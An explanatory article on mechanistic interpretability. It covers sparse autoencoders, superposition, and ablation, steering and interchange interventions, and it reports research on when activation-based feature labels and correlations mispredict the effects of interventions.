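# Identifying features in neural networks by the effects of intervening on them

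## Features, activations and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern these operations, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate results mean. Researchers therefore look for features, the internal units a network uses to represent things like a language, a person or the tone of a sentence. They usually name a feature after the inputs on which it is active. For example, they call an internal quantity a bridge feature if it is high on text about bridges. They can instead identify a feature by its interventional profile, the pattern of changes that follows when someone removes, strengthens or swaps the feature on many different inputs.

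### Layers, the residual stream and logits

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It processes the text through a series of layers, and at each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers called an activation. An activation contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers speak of an activation space, and of directions in it, because a list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space.

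Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that suits interventions particularly well. An embedding step first turns each token into a vector, h₀. Each layer then has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it by multiplying it with a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream. Writing aₖ and mₖ for what attention and the MLP add at layer k, and leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after n layers is

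hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Finally, an "unembedding" matrix turns the last vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model assigns the highest probability to the token with the highest logit.

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can add or subtract a vector at one layer and let the rest of the network run as usual. The change affects the logits directly, through the sum, and indirectly, through every later layer that reads the altered sum. Elhage and Nanda's group saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove what earlier layers wrote, so a measured effect can include how later layers respond to the change as well as its direct effect.

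Because the residual stream is a sum, the architecture does not single out any of its individual coordinates. If one rotated the whole space and every matrix that maps into or out of it to match, the network would behave identically. This fails inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way.

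### From neurons to directions

A single neuron sometimes corresponds to a single feature, but often it responds to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point to a neuron in a vision model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and to one in a small language model that fires for a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Other built-in parts of a network have similar problems. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations may span several layers.

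The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In d dimensions, only d directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, every direction not exactly perpendicular to it picks up some false activity. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active at the same time, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference.

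Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs x in which each entry stood for one feature, equal to zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained the network to compress x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with errors on important features weighted more heavily. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. In runs with twenty features and about five dimensions, raising the sparsity made the network store more features than it had dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions,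 at any sparsity.

Whether large language models do the same is less settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though the network has no superposition.

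The shift from neurons to directions is better supported than any single explanation of why neurons are misleading. It is usually stated as the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction, adding more of that direction to the activations pushes behaviour towards the concept, and the projection of an activation onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but substantial evidence that not all do, since some representations are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces. Defining a feature as a direction is therefore a poor choice, even though directions are the usual candidates for features.

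### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, finding them means splitting each activation into a few pieces drawn from a long list of possible pieces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns both the list and the splitting. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes one number for every entry i in the list:

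fᵢ(h) = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)ᵢ

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

ĥ = b + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + …

Here h is the activation, training sets W, b and c, and each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. An entry in the list, or dictionary, is a latent; it has an activation value fᵢ(h) and a decoder direction dᵢ. The values together form the sparse code, because training drives most of them to zero on any given input. What the decoder misses, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

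‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁(h) + f₂(h) + …)

where λ sets the price of using latents. The fixed length of the directions matters more than it might seem. Without it, training could shrink all the values and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty and leave the code no sparser.

In a two-dimensional example, let the dictionary have three latents with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let b be zero, let every entry of c be −0.5, and let the rows of W equal the three directions. (In a real SAE, the rows of W, which determine when a latent is active, generally differ from the directions, which determine what adding the latent does.) For the activation h = (4, 3), the encoder computes 3.5, 2.5 and −5.3, and the ReLU turns the last into 0. The sparse code is (3.5, 2.5, 0), the reconstruction is (3.5, 2.5) and the error is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the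 loss is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. For the activation (−1.2, −1.6), which is twice d₃, the code is (0, 0, 1.5). Although the three latents share two dimensions, the ReLU removes the interference between them in this example.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. The errors are also substantial. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. Performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. They also cite evidence that the error is partly predictable from the activation, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some structure.

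The SAE's training objective involves only activations, so what the rest of the network does with a direction has no influence on which directions the SAE learns. Bricken and colleagues concluded that downstream effects can therefore serve as a separate check on the latents. By their criteria, the latents in a good decomposition have understandable activating conditions and understandable effects, and the two agree.

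### Ablation, steering and interchange

Measuring an effect requires a readout. Suppose the example's layer is the last one and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. For an activation (x, y), let the logit of A be 2x + y and the logit of B be x + 2y. The activation h = (4, 3) gives 11 for A and 10 for B, so the model gives A the higher probability.

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. Zero ablation takes all of it away:

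h′ = h − fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Mean ablation leaves the latent at mᵢ, its average value over some set of inputs:

h′ = h − (fᵢ(h) − mᵢ) dᵢ

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the direction, whatever the latent's value was:

h′ = h + α dᵢ

An interchange intervention gives the latent the value it takes on another input, whose activation is s:

h′ = h + (fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Applied to the first latent, with m₁ = 1, α = 2 and s = (2, 5), so that f₁(s) = 1.5, the formulas give these results:

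| Intervention on latent 1 | New activation | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 11 | 10 |
| Zero ablation | (0.5, 3) | 4 | 6.5 |
| Mean ablation | (1.5, 3) | 6 | 7.5 |
| Steering | (6, 3) | 15 | 12 |
| Interchange | (2, 3) | 7 | 8 |

Both kinds of ablation and the interchange flip the prediction to B, by different margins, and steering strengthens the preference for A. All four interventions leave the reconstruction error in place. If the network had run on the SAE's reconstruction instead, the logits would have dropped to 9.5 and 8.5 before any intervention, and the measured change would have included both that drop and the effect of the latent.

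Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, distinguish interventions that set a quantity to a definite value, such as zero ablation, from those that modify it without fixing it, such as steering. The distinction matters because steering along a latent's direction may not switch that latent on, as the third latent shows. It is inactive on h, so ablating it changes nothing. Steering along its direction d₃ with α = 5 has a large effect, moving the activation to (1, −1) and the logits to 1 and −1. Yet the SAE's code for (1, −1) is (0.5, 0, 0), so latent 3 is still off, because the addition only cancelled most of what latents 1 and 2 represented.

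### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input, such as the text being about the Golden Gate Bridge; for the internal state that carries this information through the network; and for an entry in a learned dictionary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the first two using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The internal state is the vehicle of a representation, and the external condition it represents is the content. Vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output, while content explains why they do so. Which contents a model represents and which directions or neurons carry them are separate research questions, and answering one may not answer the other.

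A dictionary entry is a researcher's candidate for a vehicle. It may not be one, because an SAE could learn a direction that helps reconstruct activations but that the network doesn't use. Many researchers now call dictionary entries "latents", partly to avoid confusions such as mistaking an entry for a vehicle.

Some definitions of a feature are stricter than others. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of a representation, and leave whether it means anything to further evidence. Barez and colleagues require a structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects it. A direction that correlates perfectly with French text but has no effect on anything would therefore meet only the first definition.

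Williams and colleagues raise a harder problem, which philosophers call the search for a theory of content. Such a theory would explain what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might lie in the inputs that produce the state, the outputs it leads to, the training examples, or its relations to other states. Anyone who names a feature after its top-activating texts is relying on the inputs to determine its content, usually without arguing for that choice. Interventions provide evidence about the outputs, but they act on vehicles, the states that carry content, so conclusions about the content itself must still be inferred.

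### When two candidates are the same feature

SAEs trained on the same data do not always learn the same dictionary, and other methods produce their own candidate directions. A researcher can easily find two candidates without knowing whether they are the same feature. Showing that both represent the same concept doesn't settle this, because a model can have several representations of one concept. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that finding a direction that steers a chat model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that this direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

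Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level, and different decompositions of a network may likewise suit different purposes. This is a fair reason not to expect a single correct list of features, but a researcher who has picked a purpose still needs to know which candidate features are interchangeable for it.

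Intervening on a single input can fail to distinguish two latents. Suppose the example also includes an alternative to latent 1 that has the same direction, (1, 0), but whose value is the average of the two coordinates, or zero if that average is negative. On h = (4, 3), both latents have the value 3.5, so ablating either one gives the same activation and the same logits. On s = (2, 5), latent 1 has the value 1.5, while the alternative still has the value 3.5. Zero ablation therefore gives logits of 6 and 10.5 for latent 1, and 2 and 8.5 for the alternative. Steering cannot distinguish them on any input because it uses only the direction, which they share.

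Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up does not show which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet does.

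## What a feature's activations show and what they leave open

Researchers usually name a latent by running the model over a large body of text, collecting the passages where the latent is most active, and looking for what those passages share. These top-activating examples are a small part of the latent's activation profile, the record of how strongly it is active across many contexts when nobody intervenes. If the examples are a poor sample of the profile, the label can be wrong, and looking at more varied text can correct it. But even a complete profile doesn't show what the network does with the latent, so a label can fit every activating text and still lead a researcher to expect the wrong effect from an intervention.

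### Labels from top-activating examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that top-activating examples can be badly misleading. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded the 768 numbers, which they called neurons, in its final layer at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. On 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were questions about what a particular song means. On 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from online novels, a character took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had looked at only one of these collections could have confidently chosen a label that would have failed on the other two.

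Neuron 221 was not unusual. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a given direction. Random directions may have matched neurons partly because these "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates, which the architecture hardly distinguishes from other directions.

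The geometry of the activations explains much of the illusion. Each text collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy. Sentences that are close together in this space also tend to resemble each other. The few sentences farthest along any direction within one collection are therefore similar, whether or not the direction represents what they share. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some saw patterns far more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

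Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions with a more stable meaning. For about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and words they tested, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, in all four datasets as the neuron's value rose. This would almost never happen by chance. They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

The illusion may not carry over unchanged to SAEs. BERT's neurons have some value on every sentence, but an SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so researchers can examine every input that activates it, not just the extremes. This method does not find texts that fit the pattern but leave the latent at zero.

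### Testing a latent on new texts

The activating examples for a "harmful requests" latent may all be harmful requests, even if the latent is off for half of all harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this kind of failure in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they collected 15 activating excerpts, asked a language model to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

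The language model received no label for the latent. If it had, a low score could have meant either that the latent was unreliable or that the label was wrong. In preliminary tests, adding automatically written descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 that an automatic test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were good imitations, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real activating examples. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83%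 of genuine activating texts, so bad imitations explain few of the failures.

About 6% of the interpretable latents therefore had poor sensitivity, but the sample was favourable because Tian and colleagues kept only latents that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens and that usually stayed active when they shortened the text. These filters removed 79% of the latents in this SAE, including all the rare ones and many that depend on long contexts.

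Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million latents compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. The sparsity penalty is lower if only the algebra latent is active on algebra texts, so the mathematics latent ends up inactive on them. Ablating the mathematics latent would then show nothing about how the model handles algebra, even though the latent's label implies that it covers algebra.

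Researchers can also write several related prompts and compare a latent's activity across them. Suppose a latent is active on "Lyon" in a prompt that asks which country Lyon is in. If the researcher changes the city, the latent may be active on the new name too, or it may stay off. Other latents may be most active on the last word before the answer, whatever the city. The comparison can separate latents that look alike on a single prompt and suggest what role each might play. So far this work is mostly informal. A role inferred from activations is a hypothesis about the latent's effects, and only an intervention can test it.

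### Identical records, different effects

Better sampling of natural inputs cannot always show which quantities a network's output depends on. Suppose a layer contains two quantities, h₁ and h₂, that are equal on every natural input. Network A outputs 3h₁ and network B outputs 3h₂. The two networks have the same activations and outputs on every natural input, so any correlation or other statistic computed from them is also the same. But if a researcher sets h₁ to zero on an input where both quantities are 2, A's output falls from 6 to 0 while B's stays at 6.

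*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Let h be the activation, F(h) the output the researcher measures, and Δ(h) the edit, which is the vector the intervention adds to h. The gradient ∇F(h) gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of h. For one input, the edit's first-order effect on the output is Δ(h) · ∇F(h), the change that would result if the output kept changing at its initial rate throughout the edit. Guo and colleagues call the average of this effect over a set of inputs the intervention's attribution.

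Let V be the set of all sums of multiples of the differences between activations in the record. In the example, every difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so V is a diagonal line. Removing h₁ moves the activation horizontally, off that line. Proposition 1 states that if the average edit u lies outside V, the record is compatible with every value of the attribution, whether positive, negative or zero. The proposition assumes that adding a linear function to any function the network might compute gives another function it might compute.

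The proof constructs a second function that gives the same record:

1. Split u into a part inside V and a part w perpendicular to V. Because u lies outside V, w is not zero.
2. Choose any activation x from the record and any number t, and define G(h) = F(h) + t w · (h − x).
3. For every activation h in the record, h − x lies in V, so w · (h − x) = 0 and G(h) = F(h). The functions F and G therefore give the same record.
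4. The gradient of G is ∇F(h) + t w. The attribution under G is therefore the attribution under F plus t (u · w), and u · w = ‖w‖² because w is perpendicular to the rest of u.
5. Since ‖w‖² is positive and t can be any number, the attribution can be any number.

In the example, F is network A and the edit adds 1 to h₁, so u = (1, 0). The part of u perpendicular to the diagonal is w = (½, −½). With t = −6, G(h) is 3h₂, which is network B. The attribution changes by −6 × ½ = −3, from 3 for A to 0 for B. The construction shifts an edit's full effect by the same amount as its first-order effect, so the result applies to complete ablations as well as very small changes.

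Even when an edit stays inside V, the recorded activations may not determine its effect. If the only recorded activations are −1 and 1, the functions h and h³ give the same outputs, but at both points h has slope 1 and h³ has slope 3, so a small edit changes the output of h³ about three times as much.

How much the proposition matters in practice depends on how varied the inputs are. A record of n prompts gives a V of at most n − 1 dimensions. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the models' activations contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers at each position. More than 99.9% of the median steering edit's length lay outside V. With enough varied prompts, V could fill the whole space, and the proposition would no longer apply. Activations on natural text may still vary very little along some directions, in which case the record would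 provide little information about those directions.

The proposition also concerns only what one can infer from activations and outputs. Interpretability researchers often have the model's weights too, so they can compute F on any activation, including ones that no natural input produces. They can also compute the gradient exactly with one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to find how an output depends on the network's internal numbers. In the example, the gradient is (3, 0) for network A and (0, 3) for network B, which distinguishes the two. Guo and colleagues make this point themselves. They criticize the common practice of selecting latents by correlation and then intervening on them, when a backward pass would provide more relevant evidence with little computation.

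### Why correlations mispredict interventions

Correlations might still be a useful guide in practice, even if they guarantee nothing. To compare them with attributions, one has to turn them into a prediction about a specific edit. Guo and colleagues used a linear probe for this. They projected each activation onto a latent's decoder direction and fitted a straight line that predicts the output from the result. The line's slope times the average change that the edit makes to the projection gives the probe's prediction. Their Theorem 1 splits the gap exactly:

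probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

In each row of the following table, only one of these terms is nonzero. The two values of h in the top and bottom rows are equally common.

| Nonzero term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | h is −1 or 1 | h³ | Add 1 to h | 1 | 3 |
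| Omitted-variable term | h₁ = h₂ | 3h₂ | Add 1 to h₁ | 3 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | h is 0 or 2 | h²/4 | Set h to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The Stein residual arises because a line through widely spaced points can have a different slope from the curve at those points. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation, or if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with variation in every direction.

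The omitted-variable term arises because a latent's slope also includes the effects of everything that varies with the latent. In network B, for example, a probe on h₁ predicts that adding 1 to h₁ will raise the output by 3, although B uses only h₂. The omitted variable can also be at another token position. If the probe uses only the final position and the latent is never active there, the probe predicts that ablating the latent will do nothing, even if the latent's activations earlier in the text have a large effect.

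The edit–gradient covariance is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every input. In an ablation, the edit depends on the latent's value, which may be largest on the inputs where the output is most sensitive to it. In the table's last row, the latent is either at 0, where the output's slope is 0, or at 2, where the slope is 1. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives −½, but averaging the products gives −1. Latents that are rarely active are prone to this discrepancy because their values vary widely relative to their average.

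The last row also shows a weakness of attributions. Setting h to zero lowers the output by 0 in one case and by 1 in the other, an average of ½. The probe predicts this correctly, but the attribution is twice the true effect because the curve flattens as h approaches zero. An attribution is exact only for very small edits or for outputs that are linear in the activation, so whether it predicts the effects of real ablations has to be tested.

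### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public SAE at one layer of each model. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to measure effects. The readout was the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. Most analyses compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mainly have captured differences between answers and prompt lengths.

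Many of the latents were selected with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how important each latent is for predicting the output while accounting for correlations between latents. For these latents, the median attribution of a steering edit was only 3 to 5% of the probe's prediction. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each about as large as the prediction. Noise in the fitted slopes could also inflate the predictions, but simulations of noise alone never produced a median gap this large.

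A second test steered in very small steps along the directions of the ten latents per task with the steepest probe slopes. The probe's predictions were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution was closer to the measured effect than the probe's prediction was in all 380 combinations of latent and task, and it was almost exactly right in the median case. Close agreement is expected here, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the median case.

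Steering by larger amounts is more informative. When the researchers steered each FDFI latent by its highest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign in 95 to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe had the right sign in 65 to 83%. The attribution was off by more than half of its own size in 4 to 24% of cases. It was off by this much in 65 to 74% of cases when they steered by five times that activation.

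In the ablation tests, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero at every position except the first, then compared the measured change on each prompt with the changes predicted by the gradient and the probe. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%.

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a wrong sign, and the probe predicted no change whenever the latent was off at the final position. Its score, which looks worse than guessing, therefore doesn't mean that it usually predicted the opposite sign. The no-change predictions almost disappeared when they fitted probes to averages over all positions instead. The choice of position explains only part of the probe's failure, though, because the new probes still gave a different sign from the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the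 model and the kind of average, and still overstated the size of the effect.

The gradient also predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, but at only 0.60 and 0.57 on the two Gemma models.

One prompt illustrates the difference. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the one it ranked first barely changed the probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. A single backward pass predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues state that they wrote the rule for choosing this example after seeing the overall results. The rule required a case in which latents chosen by attribution had a larger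 effect than those chosen by FDFI. Only one combination of model and task qualified, so the example does not show how common the difference is.

Researchers compared the methods on 28 combinations of model and task, checking whether each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering effect per unit of displacement. For small steps, the attribution was right in all 28 cases, FDFI in four and the probe in two, while random choice would have been right in about three. The attribution's advantage shrank as the steps grew. It was right in 16 cases when the step was set to each latent's highest observed activation, and in five when the step was five times as large.

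The researchers also chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on others. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or by probe slope in all 28 cases. They had larger average effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 cases, but the average advantage was not statistically clear, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. This comparison was also post hoc, and it favours attribution somewhat because the researchers chose the attribution sets to maximise the predicted effect of this kind of ablation.

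A latent with a larger effect on the answer's log-probability isn't necessarily the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or even a good target for changing it. This measure would also miss a latent's other effects, such as changing the tone of an answer. A single backward pass gives the first-order effect of every latent in the dictionary on one output for one prompt. A different output requires another pass, and the same latent may then rank very differently.

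## What an interventional profile contains

The effect of an intervention depends on the prompt, the size of the edit and the output the researcher measures. An interventional profile records the effect as all three vary.

### A definition

Take a direction v in the activation space of one layer, and a context c, meaning an input and a token position. Let h be the activation in that context. Let F_c be everything the network computes from that activation to the readout while the rest of the input stays fixed. Adding v with strength a has the effect

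E(c, a) = F_c(h + a v) − F_c(h)

The interventional profile of v is this function over the contexts, strengths and readouts the researcher chose. If the readout is a set of logits, the profile contains no randomness. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a network gives the same result every time it runs on the same input under the same intervention, so chance enters only through the sampling of inputs and interventions. A researcher who has tested 500 contexts knows the profile exactly for those 500 and has to estimate it for any others.

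Ablation, steering and interchange all fit this form. For latent i, with v = dᵢ, they differ only in the strength:

| Intervention | Strength a |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −fᵢ(h) |
| Mean ablation | mᵢ − fᵢ(h) |
| Steering | a chosen number, the same in every context |
| Interchange with input s | fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(h) |

Steering doesn't use the latent's activation value, so a steering profile describes only the latent's direction. An ablation or interchange profile describes the whole latent, which is a direction together with a rule for when the latent is active and how strongly.

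Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured profiles of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one latent at a time in many contexts where it was active and computed the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary. Each context gives one vector, and they call the collection of these vectors the latent's effect cloud. The edit always points along −dᵢ and varies only in length, but the resulting logit changes can point in different directions because later layers process the edit together with the rest of the context. Hoang and colleagues state that a cloud depends on the dataset, the rule for selecting latents, the token position and the baseline.

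Two candidates have the same profile, relative to a set of contexts, a set of interventions and a set of readouts, if their effects are equal for every combination of context, intervention and readout. Enlarging any of these sets can reveal a difference between candidates whose profiles were the same, but it cannot make different profiles equal. All directions also need to have the same length, because otherwise v and 2v would count as different.

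Measured effects are rarely exactly equal, so researchers need a tolerance for deciding when two effects match. Suppose latents P, Q and R change a logit by 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the tolerance is 1. P matches Q and Q matches R, but P does not match R. Matching within a tolerance therefore doesn't sort candidates into separate classes unless the researcher adds a rule for grouping them.

### How the choices change the result

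Whether a direction has any effect can depend on the readout alone. In the two-token example from earlier, the logit of A is 2x + y and the logit of B is x + 2y. Adding (2, 2) to the activation raises both logits by 6, but the probabilities don't change because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

The measured effect also depends on the baseline. In the same example, with h = (4, 3), removing latent 1 from the SAE's reconstruction gives logits of 2.5 and 5. These are 7 and 3.5 lower than the reconstruction's own logits, but 8.5 and 5 lower than the original logits, because the second comparison includes the reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues used the reconstruction as their baseline to exclude that error.

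Another option is to edit the original activation, as the earlier ablation formulas do. The two methods give the same answer in this linear example, but they can differ when a later layer is nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 3.7). With the original activation, its value is 0.3, and removing latent 1 lowers it to 0. With the reconstruction, x is 3.5 and the neuron is already at 0, so removing the latent has no effect. Hoang and colleagues used both methods in the same paper. They measured effect clouds from the reconstruction, but kept the reconstruction error when they tested how removing latents affected the model's accuracy.

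Ablation involves a choice of strength that is easy to overlook. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked with pairs of prompts that ask whether a statement is true. The statement is true in one prompt and false in the other, and the wording is otherwise identical. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's values on the two prompts, and let Δ be its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the prompt under test. Replacing the neuron's value with u then amounts to a dose of

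λ = 2(m − u)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. If the neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2, well past a full swap. If the values are 3 and 2.8, zero ablation is a dose of −29. Setting the neuron to an average value of 2 gives a dose of 0 for the first pair and −9 for the second. Two neurons could therefore have different ablation effects just because ablation pushed one of them much further from its normal range.

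An intervention's effect can be measured at several strengths instead of one. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) studies networks that run auctions, and multiplies a latent's value by a factor γ, where 0 removes the latent and 1 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. It fits a slope to the outcome as γ varies, and averages the effects over auctions in which the latent is active. But averaging loses information. If removing a latent raises a logit by 2 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average is zero, as it would be for a latent that did nothing.

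The direction of an interchange can also affect the result. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online research notes, distinguishes copying an activation from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt, called denoising, from copying it the other way, called noising. Suppose the output is the larger of two quantities, p and q, which are both 1 on the normal prompt and both 0 on the altered one. Noising p leaves the output at 1, because q is still 1. Denoising p restores the output from 0 to 1. Together, the tests show that p is sufficient for the output but not necessary, and either test alone would show only one of these facts.

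### Importance, steering and circuits

A feature's causal importance is the size of its effects, which is one summary of its profile. In the two-token example, adding (1, 0) raises the logits by 2 and 1, and adding (0, 1) raises them by 1 and 2. The two effects are equally large but favour different tokens.

Hoang and colleagues also measured importance on a task where the prompt links trigger words to arbitrary labels and the model has to give the right label. Removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The nine latents therefore matter to the task as a group, but the test doesn't show what each one does or whether the model needs all of them.

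Knowing only that an intervention has some effect is even less informative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring.

A feature can also have a clear role but be useless for steering. Suppose a latent helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing the latent lowers the logit of a different word on each prompt, so adding its direction can't reliably push the model towards any particular word. The latent's profile still describes what it does, as long as the effects aren't averaged across contexts.

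A profile measured only on logits does not determine a feature's place in a circuit, the set of connected components that carry out a task. Suppose a latent in layer 5 matters only because it activates a latent in layer 9, and nothing else activates the layer-9 latent. Removing either one gives the same logits. Adding layer 7 as a readout distinguishes the two latents, because only removing the layer-5 latent can change activations there.

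### Six levels of claim

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, sort claims about features into six levels:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder estimates the feature's value from the activations better than a prediction that ignores them |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to a stated accuracy |
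| L3, identification | A method recovers the feature's direction itself, up to order, sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing activations with their reconstructions preserves the model's behaviour |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account in terms of features predicts effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

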